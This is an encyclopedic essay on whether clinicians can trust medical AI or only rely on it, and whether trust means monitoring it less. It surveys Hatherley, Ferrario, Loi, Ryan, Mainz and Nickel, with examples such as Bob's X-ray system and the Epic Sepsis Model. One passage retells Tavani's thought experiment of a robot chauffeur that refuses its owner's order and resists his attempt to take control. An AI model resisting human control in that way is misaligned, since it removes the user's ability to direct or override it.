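# Trust in medical AI, and whether clinicians may stop monitoring it

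## What it means to rely on, trust and monitor a medical algorithm

Medical AI systems read scans, estimate a patient's risk of an illness or propose a treatment, usually after training on large collections of past cases. Medical ethicists and philosophers of technology disagree about whether clinicians should trust these systems, partly because they disagree about what trust is.

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describes Bob, a lung specialist in a busy city hospital who has to determine whether a patient's chest X-ray shows COVID-19. Bob runs the image through an AI system built for this task. He can act on the system's reading at once, or he can look at the image again himself, ask a colleague or order another test. He cannot know at that moment whether the reading is correct, since he would not need the system if he already knew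 the diagnosis. If he follows a wrong reading, he overrelies on the system, and if he rejects a correct one, he underrelies on it. A second look may prevent either mistake, but it takes time that other patients also need.

Some philosophers hold that trusting the system just means relying on it while rarely or never checking it. If they are right, asking whether Bob should trust the system is partly asking whether he may stop checking it.

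### Reliance and reliability

Philosophers largely agree on what reliance is. Ferrario adopts the epistemologist Sanford Goldberg's formulation, in which relying on something to behave a certain way means acting on the supposition that it will. We can rely on people, artefacts or natural processes. For example, a traveller relies on the ticket seller and a sailor relies on the tide. Bob relies on the AI system when he chooses a treatment on the supposition that the system has classified the image correctly.

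Supposing is weaker than believing, so Bob may have real doubts about the reading and still rely on it, because he has to base the treatment plan on something. Goldberg allows that people can rely on things without being aware of it, as most people rely on the floor. A doctor can therefore doubt a reading without checking it, or check a reading they feel sure of.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, define reliance more narrowly. It requires that both parties pursue the same goal, that the one who relies gives success a probability above zero, and that the relation concerns one task over a limited time. They mean their theory to cover artificial agents as well as people, but the shared-goal condition is hard to apply to software. Under Goldberg's definition, we can say that Bob relies on a program without first settling whether the program has goals.

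Reliability is a property of the system and does not depend on who uses it. Ferrario describes it as the capacity to perform an intended function without failure, which engineers usually express as a probability over time. For Bob's system, it means how often the program classifies chest images correctly under stated conditions, including the patients, the X-ray machines and how common the disease is. A figure measured on adults in one hospital is weak evidence of how the system will perform on children in another until someone has tested it there. Bob may still ignore a reliable system or rely on an unreliable one.

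### What trust is supposed to add

Most philosophers regard trust as a kind of reliance but not mere reliance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. The usual way of showing the difference goes back to Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. She writes that after someone has poisoned the food in the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They still rely on the shop but no longer trust it. In her view, they have stopped relying on other people's good will, as opposed to those people's habits, fears or wish for profit.

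Baier's test for distinguishing trust from mere reliance is how we can respond when things go wrong. People we trust can betray us, or at least let us down, whereas things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but they could not have accused him of letting them down, because they had never depended on his good will toward them. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, apply the same test to objects. A friend who gives away a secret owes an apology, but nobody can sensibly demand one from a light bulb, or accuse a car of betrayal when it does not start, even if we sometimes say that we trust the car. According to Cogley, to feel betrayed is to feel that someone has violated an important relationship, which disappointment does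 not involve.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley wrote that trust involves reliance "plus some extra factor". Theorists disagree about what that factor is. Baier proposes good will. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that we trust people when we expect them to count our interests among their own because they want the relationship to last. Hawley herself proposes commitment. According to Metapsychology's review of her book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, she holds that we trust a person with a task when we think she is committed to it and we rely on her to honour that commitment. We distrust her when we think she is committed but do not rely on her to follow through. On this account, we can also neither trust nor distrust someone. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a patient who neither trusts nor distrusts her physician to repair her car, since car repair is not part of a physician's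 task.

None of these proposals has won general agreement. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim, so trust must involve more than relying on good will. Parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting misuse but hoping to teach responsibility, seem to trust without being open to betrayal in the ordinary way. Other theorists, who hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views, reject the search for an extra factor and argue that we trust people whenever we judge the risk of relying on them to be low. The betrayal test is therefore a good guide to how people commonly use the word "trust", but some kinds of trust may not pass it.

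One tradition connects trust with leaving others alone. Baier later remarked that trust involves monitoring others less, and some recent authors have based a definition of trust on that idea. Others doubt the connection. In *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, Gordon (2022) objects that philosophers often take the tension between monitoring and trusting for granted.

Whichever account of trust one prefers, trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. People can trust someone who is not at all trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified. Some writers on AI equate a system's trustworthiness with its reliability, while others think a system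 can be reliable without being trustworthy.

### What counts as monitoring

Most of this literature takes its definition of monitoring from the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, and Loi and colleagues quote both parts of it. The first part is that monitoring aims to ascertain whether the other party has carried out the action successfully, or whether some state of affairs has come about. The second is that it involves dealing with deviations and unforeseen events and adjusting the process. A doctor who noticed a wrong reading but left it in the patient's record would have done only the first part.

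Loi and colleagues add that monitoring must require the monitor to give something up, such as the three hours a week an academic spends supervising a doctoral student. By this standard, Bob in Ferrario's story monitors a great deal. He studies the system's documentation and compares it with the latest research, interrupts colleagues on their rounds for second opinions, and gets a data engineer to build him an interface that shows when the model was last retrained. His colleagues follow the system's correct readings and reject its wrong ones just as well as he does, with far less effort. So how well someone relies on a system is distinct from how much they monitor it, at least in principle.

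Monitoring can also be a duty. Bob may want to check the system less as he gets to know it, but the hospital's policy still requires a sequence of checks before he records a treatment decision. An observer who saw him doing these checks could not infer that he doubted the system's reading.

A doctor who wants to check an AI's output may lack the means, because looking at the same image again helps only if it can reveal something new. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) describes an observational study by Lebovitz and colleagues in three departments of a teaching hospital, where radiologists' own readings regularly differed from the AI's. With a chest CT scan, the radiologists could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images to work out what lay behind an unexplained mark. They had almost no such options with a single X-ray of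 a hand. In two of the three departments, clinicians either accepted or dismissed the AI's output without scrutinising it.

### Checking one output and watching the whole system

"Monitoring" covers two activities, done by different people. Case-by-case checking means assessing a single reading before acting on it, as Bob does. The clinician who handles the patient does this, sometimes with a colleague's help. System-level monitoring means following performance over many cases. A hospital can compare several months of AI readings with the diagnoses that doctors finally reached. A manufacturer can collect error reports from all the sites that use its product, and a regulator can demand such data and restrict a product that performs badly.

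Writers on trust do not always distinguish checking a single output from checking the system as a whole. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi list under monitoring both the discussion of a single output with colleagues or patients and activities such as debugging, looking for bias in the training data and analysing errors. Discussing an output concerns the current patient, while an error analysis needs data from many past patients. Ferrario and Loi do separate monitoring from what happens before clinical use, when physicians can try the system on test cases and compare its performance with their own. Such a trial may give good grounds for relying on the system later, but it cannot reveal what goes wrong after deployment.

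A hypothetical example shows why neither activity can replace the other. Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 2 wrong readings in 100 to 4 because the hospital has bought new X-ray machines. A physician who sees 25 readings a month would meet, on average, one error every two months before the change and one a month after it. Even if she caught every error, she could hardly distinguish the increase from bad luck. A hospital group with 5,000 readings a month would see its monthly errors rise from about 100 to about 200. But it would learn this too late to help the patient whose reading was wrong on the first day, who needed someone to check the image in time.

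Clinicians can therefore stop checking each case without ending system-level monitoring. Bob may stop rechecking each X-ray because his hospital still audits the system every month. Much of the dispute about trust depends on which of these activities an author has in mind. A philosopher who writes that trust excludes monitoring may not disagree with a hospital manager who insists that no AI should run unmonitored, because the philosopher may mean checking each case and the manager may mean auditing the system.

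It also matters who does the monitoring. In the definition that Loi and colleagues use, monitoring is something the relying party does, so the hospital's audits don't count as Bob's monitoring. On an account that ties trust to low monitoring, Bob could therefore trust the system highly while the hospital, which also relies on it, trusted it much less. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) allow for such arrangements in *Trust and control*. They grant that control is opposed to trust in a strict sense, but argue that control also complements strict trust, and that the two together make up the wider trust people need before they can depend on another agent's action.

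### How much the human still does

What a clinician can check depends on the job the hospital has given the system. In Bob's case, the AI advises and the clinician decides. Hanhart and Zohar's examples of this role come from eye medicine, where software outlines the layers of the retina on a cross-sectional scan and an ophthalmologist then reads the result. The classification depends on what the human does, not on the technology, so a program that drafts clinical notes also has this role as long as a doctor reads and corrects them.

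In other settings, the AI sorts cases and directs human attention to some of them. The Epic Sepsis Model, used in hundreds of American hospitals, alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Checking each alert, however carefully, cannot reveal the patients with sepsis whom the model fails to flag. Hanhart and Zohar cite an external evaluation by Wong and colleagues in which the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis.

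Finally, the AI may act alone. IDx-DR, which the United States Food and Drug Administration authorised in April 2018, analyses photographs of the retina in primary care and issues a referral decision that no physician reviews at the point of care. A clinic that uses a system this way does not, by design, check each case, so any monitoring must be of the system as a whole.

"Should doctors trust medical AI?" thus combines several questions. Can anyone trust an algorithm, or only rely on it? May the people who use one stop monitoring it, and if so, at which level and in which role? Should medicine aim for trust in its algorithms at all, or would well-founded reliance be enough? An answer to one need not settle the others. For example, a philosopher who thinks software is the wrong kind of thing to trust would still have to decide whether Bob should look at the X-ray again.

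## The argument that medical AI can be relied on but not trusted

The philosopher Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that medical AI can be reliable and that people can rely on it, but that nobody can trust it, however accurate it becomes. Some writers on machine learning think that accuracy is enough to make a system "trustworthy", the term that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used in its 2019 guidelines. Hatherley quotes the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who says that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model should be "demonstrably trustworthy". Hatherley rejects that definition of trust.

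Hatherley would worry less if AI remained a tool like the stethoscope. Patients rely on the stethoscope, but they trust the physician who interprets what she hears. He expects deep learning to change this. He argues that if a system outperforms doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will be obliged to defer to it. Patients will then depend more on the system's judgement than on the doctor's, so it will matter whether AI is the kind of thing they can trust.

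### A burglar and a patient

Hatherley compares two people who rely on someone else. Stan, a thief, has watched a wealthy homeowner, Jane, leave at 9 am and return at 7 pm every Monday for a month. He plans to burgle her house next Monday and relies on her to keep to her routine. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, which his general practitioner, Dr Smith, has helped him manage for 15 years. When his pain gets much worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she can relieve it somehow. Brendan trusts Dr Smith, but it seems wrong to say that Stan trusts Jane in the same way, however sure he is that she will go out.

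Hatherley does not number the steps of his argument, but it comes to this:

1. Trusting someone to do something involves more than relying on them to do it.
2. What trust adds is either a suitable motive in the trusted party, or an obligation which that party can bear and for which others can blame it if it fails.
3. Medical AI has no motives.
4. Medical AI cannot bear obligations, and nobody can sensibly blame it.
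5. So people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it, and calling it trustworthy can only mean that it is reliable.

Hatherley's account of the motive draws on Baier's idea of good will and on Hardin's view that our interests must be "encapsulated" in those of the person we trust. Hardin wrote that he might come to rely heavily on a fully programmed automaton but would not, in the usual sense, trust it, even if it were programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them. The philosopher Karen Jones adds that we expect a person we trust to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". Dr Smith may try harder because she knows that Brendan is counting on her, but a diagnostic program has no such thought to motivate it.

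The obligation comes from theories that distinguish two kinds of expectation. We rely on people when we predict that they will do something, and we trust them when we judge that they ought to do it. Hatherley infers that trusting someone obliges them at least to make a genuine attempt. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who trusts a dermatologist friend to take out their wisdom teeth, which the friend lacks the skill to do. But clinicians are normally obliged to do what patients have entrusted to them. If an AI system misdiagnosed a patient who then died an avoidable death, Hatherley thinks it would be misguided to blame the system. We would instead consider whether its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital were to blame. He compares saying that we trust an AI to saying that we trust the sun to rise in the east, when we only confidently expect it to.

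The two stories support the first premise better than the second. Stan's case differs from Brendan's in several ways. Jane has never heard of Stan, has agreed to nothing and would presumably call the police if she knew what he was planning. Dr Smith knows Brendan well and has a professional duty to him. The contrast shows that some reliance is not trust, but not which of these differences matters. Hatherley depends on a survey of existing theories to identify a motive or an obligation as the missing element, and the survey leaves out the risk-assessment views, which require neither.

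Hatherley also says in a footnote that he is discussing only interpersonal trust, not the "social" trust that patients have in a hospital or in medicine as a whole. Software can be expected to fail a test designed for relationships between people. To conclude that AI cannot appropriately be trusted on any familiar account of trust, he would also have to address accounts with weaker requirements.

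### Rational, affective and normative trust

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) does deal with one of them. Ryan, also a philosopher, sorts theories of trust into three groups. On rational accounts, we trust someone when we calculate that they will do what we want, whatever their reasons. On affective accounts, we also expect them to act from good will towards us. On normative accounts, we expect them to do what they ought to do. The table gives the components Ryan finds in each group and his verdict on narrow AI (systems built for limited tasks).

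| Component of trust | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can narrow AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the other party will act | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Belief that the other party is competent | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Vulnerability to what the other party does | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Possibility of betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
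| Motive of the other party | Irrelevant | Good will | Commitment to the relationship | No |

Narrow AI thus meets every condition of the rational account. But Ryan argues that this account describes reliance, not trust, so meeting its conditions does not show that people can trust AI.

Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female employees well only because he fears legal sanctions. They may find him reliable, but if they know why he behaves well, he can disappoint them but not betray them. On the rational account, they could still trust him, because his past conduct supports the prediction that he will keep behaving well. Ryan takes this as a reason to reject the account. He also uses Onora O'Neill's observation that trust can go beyond the evidence of reliability, as when people make peace with an enemy who has broken agreements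 before. We expect competent people with the same evidence to agree about how reliable someone is, but we don't expect them all to trust that person.

Neither example is conclusive. Peace treaties show that people can trust someone despite a poor record, but they don't show that relying on someone because of a good record isn't trust. A defender of the rational account can say that the women trust their employer to behave properly at work, even though they think badly of his character. Ryan can exclude such cases only by using the betrayal test, which people who hold a risk-assessment view already reject as a condition of trust.

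Ryan's argument that AI fails the test is stronger. He retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Herman Tavani about a self-driving car with a humanlike robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take control of the car. Tavani feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betraying him, because its programming did not allow it to do anything else.

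Ryan grants that engineers might program an AI with some kind of motivational states, but he argues that it would still feel nothing, so its decisions would not matter to it and a patient's dependence could not move it. This argument does not depend on performance, so a system far more accurate or independent than those of 2020 would be no more eligible for affective trust unless there were reason to think it had feelings.

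The argument that AI cannot be trusted does not imply that people should distrust it. Ryan quotes Jones, who writes that various forms of relying on things and taking them for granted lie between trust and distrust. Hawley's commitment account leads to the same conclusion, because we can distrust only someone we believe to have a commitment. On this view, a doctor who says she distrusts a sepsis alarm after several failures would be speaking loosely, because she has only stopped relying on it.

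### Ordinary speech and the Berlin key

Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional machines*, disagree with Hatherley about, among other things, whether such talk is loose. They defend trust in medical AI against the charges that it is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous. In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) quotes their arguments at length and answers them.

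The first argument is from ordinary language. Starke and colleagues follow Wittgenstein in holding that a word's meaning is usually its use. People commonly speak of trusting local governments, healthcare systems, bridges and cars. If these uses are part of what "trust" means, the premise that trust requires the trusted party to have a motive or an obligation is false.

Hatherley replies that if use alone settled meaning, a mistake would stop being a mistake once enough people made it. For example, many people say they are jealous of a friend's new car when they are envious of it. Jealousy is the fear that someone will take what we have, and envy is the desire for what someone else has. Hatherley argues that the two concepts remain distinct however often people confuse the words, and that people who speak of trusting an AI confuse trust with reliance in the same way.

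The comparison shows that a common use of a word can still be wrong, but Hatherley still has to show that this use of "trust" is a mistake. Most people who confuse jealousy with envy would probably accept the correction once someone explained the difference. People who say they trust their hospital may not, and philosophers disagree about whether trusting an organisation means trusting something distinct from its members or only trusting the members in a complex way. So the argument from ordinary language does not refute Hatherley, but it does mean he has to explain why the concept of trust should be limited to cases involving good will or obligation. His explanation is again that we can feel betrayed only by someone we regard as responsible.

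Starke and colleagues also dispute the premises about AI itself, claiming that machines can carry intentions. They take an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Some Berlin apartment houses in the first half of the twentieth century had locks with an unusual key. After unlocking the front door, a tenant had to push the key through the keyhole to the other side, where she could remove it only after locking the door behind her. The key thus made every tenant lock up, as a conscientious caretaker might have done. Latour calls such an object an agent because it helps to bring about an end by shaping what people do. Starke and colleagues say the same of medical AI, and they conclude that its not being human is no longer enough to show that we cannot trust it.

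Hatherley answers that his case rests on AI having no concern for anyone and being unable to owe anyone anything, and never rested on its not being human. An object does not gain concern or the ability to owe by influencing people's behaviour. If a carpenter builds a dining table to impress his family, the table does not intend to impress them. In the same way, developers may want to improve patients' health without the software wanting anything.

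This answer seems right about the key. Tenants who resented having to lock the door could complain to the landlord, but not to the key. Still, the example shows something that the comparison with the sun obscures, which is that medical software, unlike the sunrise, embodies choices people made about patients' interests. For example, a team building a cancer detector has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer tumours. A patient can reasonably ask whether the team made that choice with patients in mind or to suit a hospital's budget, which is a question about motives, though the team's rather than the software's.

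Starke and colleagues also offer a weaker position that does not require the machine to have agency. We may trust a medical AI "because we trust the people who develop and regulate it", which they call indirect trust. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* comes close to this when it treats trust in AI, like trust in any other tool, as a metaphor for trust in the people who design or use it. Hatherley accepts that users may trust these people, but he sees no reason to call this trust in the system. Ryan similarly says that eBay users trust the company and its staff, but rely on the website and its algorithms.

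Trust in people should be kept separate from reliance on tools for a practical reason: well-meaning developers can build a bad system. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study on machine learning in the diagnosis of rare diseases, adopts the idea of indirect trust. But its interviewees pointed out that trusting those who develop and use the tools is not enough, because one also needs to trust how the tools perform. Whether or not "trust" is the right word for that, confidence in a tool's performance requires evidence about the tool, which the good character of its makers cannot provide.

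### Giving a system discretion

The philosopher Philip Nickel tries to keep the normative side of trust without treating software as a moral agent. His account, published in 2022, is the last objection that Hatherley answers. Nickel defines trust as a disposition to give another party discretion over some matter of value because of both predictive and normative expectations. Suppose a hospital uses a program to estimate which patients will fall ill again soon after going home. A doctor trusts the program in Nickel's sense if she lets it settle that question because she expects it to answer well and thinks it ought to, since that is what the program is for.

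Hatherley had cited Nickel and a co-author for the difference between predicting that someone will act and judging that they ought to. Nickel applies that difference to AI. He wants an account of trust that fits the attitudes clinicians can reasonably have and explains why developers who invite trust take on moral commitments. When developers invite a doctor to trust a system, they create expectations in her and so are obliged to make sure the system meets them.

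Hatherley objects first that these normative expectations are too weak. An automatic pencil sharpener ought to sharpen pencils, yet nobody trusts it to. But Nickel's definition also requires giving discretion to the thing trusted, and the owner of a pencil sharpener gives it none. An automatic blood-pressure cuff would be a harder case for Nickel, since nurses do let it settle what a patient's pressure is. If he agreed that they trust the cuff, trust would extend to the sort of instrument that Hatherley compares with a stethoscope.

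The objection does, however, point to an ambiguity in "ought". The word can describe a function, as in "a sharpener ought to work", and we call the sharpener defective if it fails. It can also describe a duty, as in "Dr Smith ought to take Brendan's pain seriously", and we can blame her if she doesn't. Hatherley's premise about obligation concerns duties. Nickel agrees that a program cannot have duties, so his normative expectations of the program itself can only concern its function.

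Nickel places the duty with the people who build, introduce and oversee the system. Clinicians "trust the practitioners through the application", he writes. Hatherley also objects that this reduces trust in AI to trust in its developers. Nickel anticipated this objection. He thinks we can accept that people do trust AI and still translate the moral side of such talk into claims about people and institutions. Hatherley sees no difference between this translation and admitting that the trust was in the developers all along.

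Nickel denies that the thing we trust must also be the one that bears the obligation. Hatherley regards this as a change of subject. They agree that the doctor depends on the program's output and that people, not the program, owe her something, but they disagree about which of these relations should be called trust. Nickel's description has the advantage of making clear that a company that advertises its product as worthy of trust takes on duties towards the doctors who believe it.

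### Mainz's objections

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, makes three objections to Hatherley, who addresses none of them in the part of his thesis that answers critics. The first is that Hatherley's survey of theories is incomplete. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, gives a functionalist account in which calling an artificial agent trustworthy means that people believe it will do what it is meant to do. Mainz argues that if some medical AI systems count as artificial agents, an account of trust between agents is more relevant to them than one of trust between persons.

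This is a fair point against a claim about all familiar accounts, but Coeckelbergh's account is a weak counterexample. Ryan reports that Coeckelbergh accepts that artefacts do not meet the criteria for trust, and speaks of "quasi trust" in things that appear to us as somewhat like other people. The definition Mainz quotes also makes trustworthiness depend on what people believe. By that standard, a poor system with good publicity would be trustworthy until its users found out, and so would an impostor like Zholia Alemi. Mainz does not commit himself to the account. He is agnostic about whether it reduces trust to reliability, because he thinks little depends on the answer.

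Mainz's second objection is that if trust requires motives, it is trivially true, and not troubling, that medical AI cannot be trustworthy. Someone who criticises AI on this ground is like the owner of a vintage sports car who complains that the car does not love him back. We mostly care whether an algorithm is accurate and consistent, though Mainz adds that we should also care about matters such as bias. Like Ryan, he is talking about present systems, not a conscious machine, which might well raise the question of trust.

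This objection challenges the importance of Hatherley's conclusion without disputing any of his premises. Hatherley could accept part of it, since he himself recommends that the European project of "trustworthy AI" become one of "reliable AI". Mainz and Hatherley both quote the same sentence by Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, who write that a practitioner should treat a more accurate and reliable source as an expert and align her verdicts with it. Mainz takes this to show that reliability is what counts. Hatherley thinks the same obligation to defer makes patients depend on AI, which they cannot trust, instead of on clinicians, whom they can.

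Mainz's last objection is that trusting people does not by itself give them any obligations. He imagines a clinician, Jones, and his patient Smith, who are both Jehovah's Witnesses, and Smith's wife Clara, who is an atheist. Jones tells Smith that he will survive surgery only if Smith's daughter gives him blood. Smith refuses, and says that he trusts Jones not to tell Clara about this option. Jones welcomes this trust and keeps quiet, and Smith dies. Hatherley's view implies that Jones was morally obliged to say nothing to Clara. Mainz finds this implausible, even if the law on medical confidentiality required Jones to keep quiet.

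Many doctors would surely disagree with him, since they regard confidentiality as a moral duty as well as a legal one. But even if Jones should have told Clara, Smith's trust could still have created an obligation, because one obligation can outweigh another. Ryan gives a clearer example, in which a man tells a friend that he has kidnapped a politician and is holding him in his basement, and asks the friend to keep this secret. The friend breaks the man's trust by going to the police, and is right to do so.

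Hatherley's conclusion would also stand if Mainz were right about Smith and Jones. Even if a clinician's duties came entirely from her profession and not from a patient's trust, she could still have duties and be blamed for neglecting them, and a program could not. The argument requires only that the trusted party be able to bear an obligation, not that trust creates one.

### What patients are owed

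Much of this dispute would disappear if both sides stopped using the word "trust". Hanhart and Zohar note that medical courses now offer to teach "calibrated trust" in algorithms, and that on Hatherley's view such courses teach a confusion. Renaming a course "calibrated reliance" would meet Hatherley's objection, but students would presumably still learn when the systems tend to fail and when to follow them.

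The disagreement is not entirely about the meaning of "trust", however. Nickel thinks that developers take on obligations when they invite trust, while Hatherley and Ryan fear that talk of trust hides who is responsible for harm. Defining "trust" cannot settle these claims, because they are about what people do when they hear the word.

Mainz and Hatherley also disagree about what a patient should receive besides a correct diagnosis. Suppose Dr Smith treats Brendan by following the advice of a system that chooses pain relief better than she does. On Mainz's view, Brendan gets most of what he needs as long as the system is reliable. Hatherley would say that Brendan also came for care from someone who has a duty to him, which no program can have, however reliable it is. Because Brendan is ill and dependent, his doctor has power over him and a duty to use it for his benefit.

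But Dr Smith can follow the system's advice on which drug to prescribe and still listen to Brendan, take responsibility for his treatment and answer to him if it goes wrong. Hatherley shows that the software cannot take over these duties, but not that she gives them up when she defers to it on one question. His prediction that patients will trust their doctors less therefore needs separate support.

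One of those duties is to care whether the advice is right, so she has to consider how often to check it. Thinking about good will and blame does not help her decide. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, who also reply to Hatherley, propose defining trust as reliance with little or no monitoring.

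## Trust defined as reliance with little monitoring

The idea that we check less on those we trust is older than the debate about medical AI. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò took it from philosophers and social scientists, many of them writing about trust between people, and turned it into a definition of trust, the anti-monitoring account.

### From human colleagues to software agents

Baier, who devised the betrayal test, also wrote in 2013 that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". On this view, a hospital manager who orders extra audits of a department shows that she trusts it less. She could still audit a department she trusts once a year, since economising on audits only means doing fewer of them. Ferrario and Loi find Baier's idea in O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures too, which warned that trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter institutional controls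 endangers that trust.

In 1988, the economist Partha Dasgupta wrote that we trust people before we can monitor what they do. So for him we need trust when checking is not yet possible, whereas Baier saw trust in the checks that we could make but don't.

The philosopher Arnon Keren argued in 2014 that reasons for trusting someone, as opposed to merely relying on them, are also reasons against monitoring them. Suppose the head of a radiology department learns that a new colleague is very conscientious. She now has a reason to expect good reports from him and a reason not to reread them. If she learned instead that he works carefully only when he thinks someone is watching, she could still rely on his reports, but only if she kept rereading them.

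In 2010 the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo applied the idea to software. Her theory of "e-trust" covers, among other things, programs that delegate tasks to other programs. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) describes how this works. A program calculates from past results how trustworthy each candidate is, picks one, and leaves it to do the task unsupervised. Trust is a feature of how the program delegates, and the more it trusts, the less effort it spends on supervision. Neither program has to feel anything. Taddeo thinks that people can trust such systems too, and Hatherley quotes her example of the Chicago police, who trust a video surveillance network to tell what is dangerous from what is not.

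Taddeo defines trustworthiness as a guarantee that the trusted party will act as expected without supervision. Ferrario and colleagues think this is too strong. Bob, the lung specialist, only needs enough confidence that his system will read an X-ray correctly to make relying on it without supervision worth the risk. They also think people sometimes trust by instinct, without forming any belief about trustworthiness. They distinguish three forms of trust to cover both kinds of case.

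### Simple, reflective and paradigmatic trust

A doctor has simple trust in a system if she is willing to rely on it for a task and plans to do so without deliberately gathering or processing further information about its ability to do that task. This doesn't depend on what she already knows, so a doctor who tested a system thoroughly for a year and then stopped has simple trust in it, and so does one who never tested it.

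Ferrario and colleagues give several reasons why people rely on others without further checks. Some are temporary, as when a manager under time pressure hands a task to a new colleague. Others are built into the situation. A small child who relies on its mother cannot assess her trustworthiness. A tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to his hotel cannot question the stranger, because they share no language. None of these people needs to believe that the other party deserves trust.

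Reflective trust is only the belief that a system is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is defined in terms of simple trust: a system is trustworthy for a task if it has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it without further checks. Someone with reflective trust may be wrong that the system has such properties. She may also hold the belief and keep checking anyway. For example, two co-workers whose countries have been at war might each conclude from their past work together that the other is trustworthy, yet be unable to overcome an instinctive suspicion.

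Paradigmatic trust combines the two. The doctor believes the system is trustworthy and is willing to rely on it without further checks. The paper suggests that this is what most people mean by "trust".

The same person can trust a system in different ways for different purposes. In one of their examples, Diana, a senior data scientist, helps build a program that makes predictions about a company's customers. She knows its structure and behaviour well, so she can have paradigmatic trust in it to predict reliably. She lacks the knowledge to judge whether it will also serve the company's wider business goals, so for that purpose she may have only simple trust. A radiologist could be in a similar position if she knew how well a program finds small lung nodules but not whether finding them helps patients live longer.

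Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, use simple trust to answer Hatherley. They argue that we can speak of trust in medical AI if we stop assuming that trust describes only relations between humans. On their definition, a physician who relies on a system's predictions with little monitoring trusts it. They reject Hatherley's premise that what trust adds to reliance must be a motive or an obligation in the trusted party, and argue that it is an attitude of the person who trusts. Bob can therefore trust his program even though it has no good will, because the definition depends only on what Bob is prepared to do.

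### Four physicians

Ferrario and Loi apply the three forms to doctors who use a medical AI. For simplicity, they assume that monitoring is either low or high, and that a doctor either has or lacks a well-founded belief that the system is trustworthy. This gives four cases.

| Physician | Well-founded belief that the AI is trustworthy | Monitoring | Form of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | Low | Paradigmatic |
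| Careful | Yes | High | Reflective only |
| Naive | No | Low | Simple, or paradigmatic with an unfounded belief |
| Sceptical | No | High | Very little or none |

The trained physician has used the system many times, knows the patterns in its errors and has discussed its internal logic in depth with the engineers who designed it. Because of what he learned, he now checks it little or not at all. The naive physician checks it just as little, but only because colleagues spoke well of it or because its interface is easy to use. If the system misread an image, both would probably miss the error, but the trained physician's decision to check so little is more likely to be right because it is based on knowledge of the system.

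The sceptical physician started his job a few days ago and has never used the tool. He checks its outputs closely and may turn to other doctors for advice. Ferrario and Loi do not criticise him for this. He has no evidence yet, so his low trust is as reasonable as the trained physician's high trust.

The careful physician fits the scheme less well. He finds the system useful but thinks its output is still too unreliable to trust blindly. He thinks it achieves what it promises as long as a skilled doctor catches the obvious errors. Ferrario and Loi say that he believes the system is trustworthy and has reflective trust in it. But by the 2019 definition, a system is trustworthy if there is good reason to rely on it without further checks, and this doctor thinks there is no such reason. He should therefore count as having no trust at all. Ferrario and Loi can include him because in this later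 paper they largely equate a system's trustworthiness with its reliability. As a result, believing a system is trustworthy no longer implies that one may leave it unchecked, since a system can be reliable enough to be worth using and still need supervision. A better example of reflective trust alone would be a doctor who accepts that his second look adds nothing but still cannot bring himself to skip it.

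The trained physician's knowledge of the system can also become outdated without his noticing. Ferrario and colleagues point out that developers often retrain AI systems on new data, so the same patient might get a different result at a different time. The physician learned about the system's errors from the version he studied, so after an update his beliefs about them may be false even though he behaves exactly as before.

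### Doctors who are not free to check

Low monitoring does not always indicate trust. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who has read in a journal how well a medical AI performed in tests, and who correctly and justifiably believes that it is trustworthy. He would like to decide whether to supervise it or test its outputs, but he is not free to, and he does little monitoring. Ferrario and Loi deny that he has warranted paradigmatic trust, which requires that the belief cause the doctor to monitor less. His belief is not the cause, because he would monitor no more if he lost it.

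The tourist who follows a stranger's gestures can't check them either, but he counts as trusting the stranger because he is willing to go without a check. The physician would check if he could, so he may not have even simple trust, which requires a willingness to rely on the system unchecked. A radiologist with thirty seconds for each image trusts the AI, at least in the simple sense, if she is happy to accept its readings, but if she would look again given another minute, she is relying on it only because she is short of time.

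This makes trust harder to observe than the definition first suggests. If a clinic uses IDx-DR to issue referral decisions without a physician's review, the absence of checks results from how the clinic has organised its work, so we can't infer from it what the staff think of the program. A hospital may also require Bob to check readings that he would otherwise have accepted. Researchers who wanted to measure trust by counting checks would need to study clinicians who can choose how much to check, or ask clinicians what they would do if they could choose.

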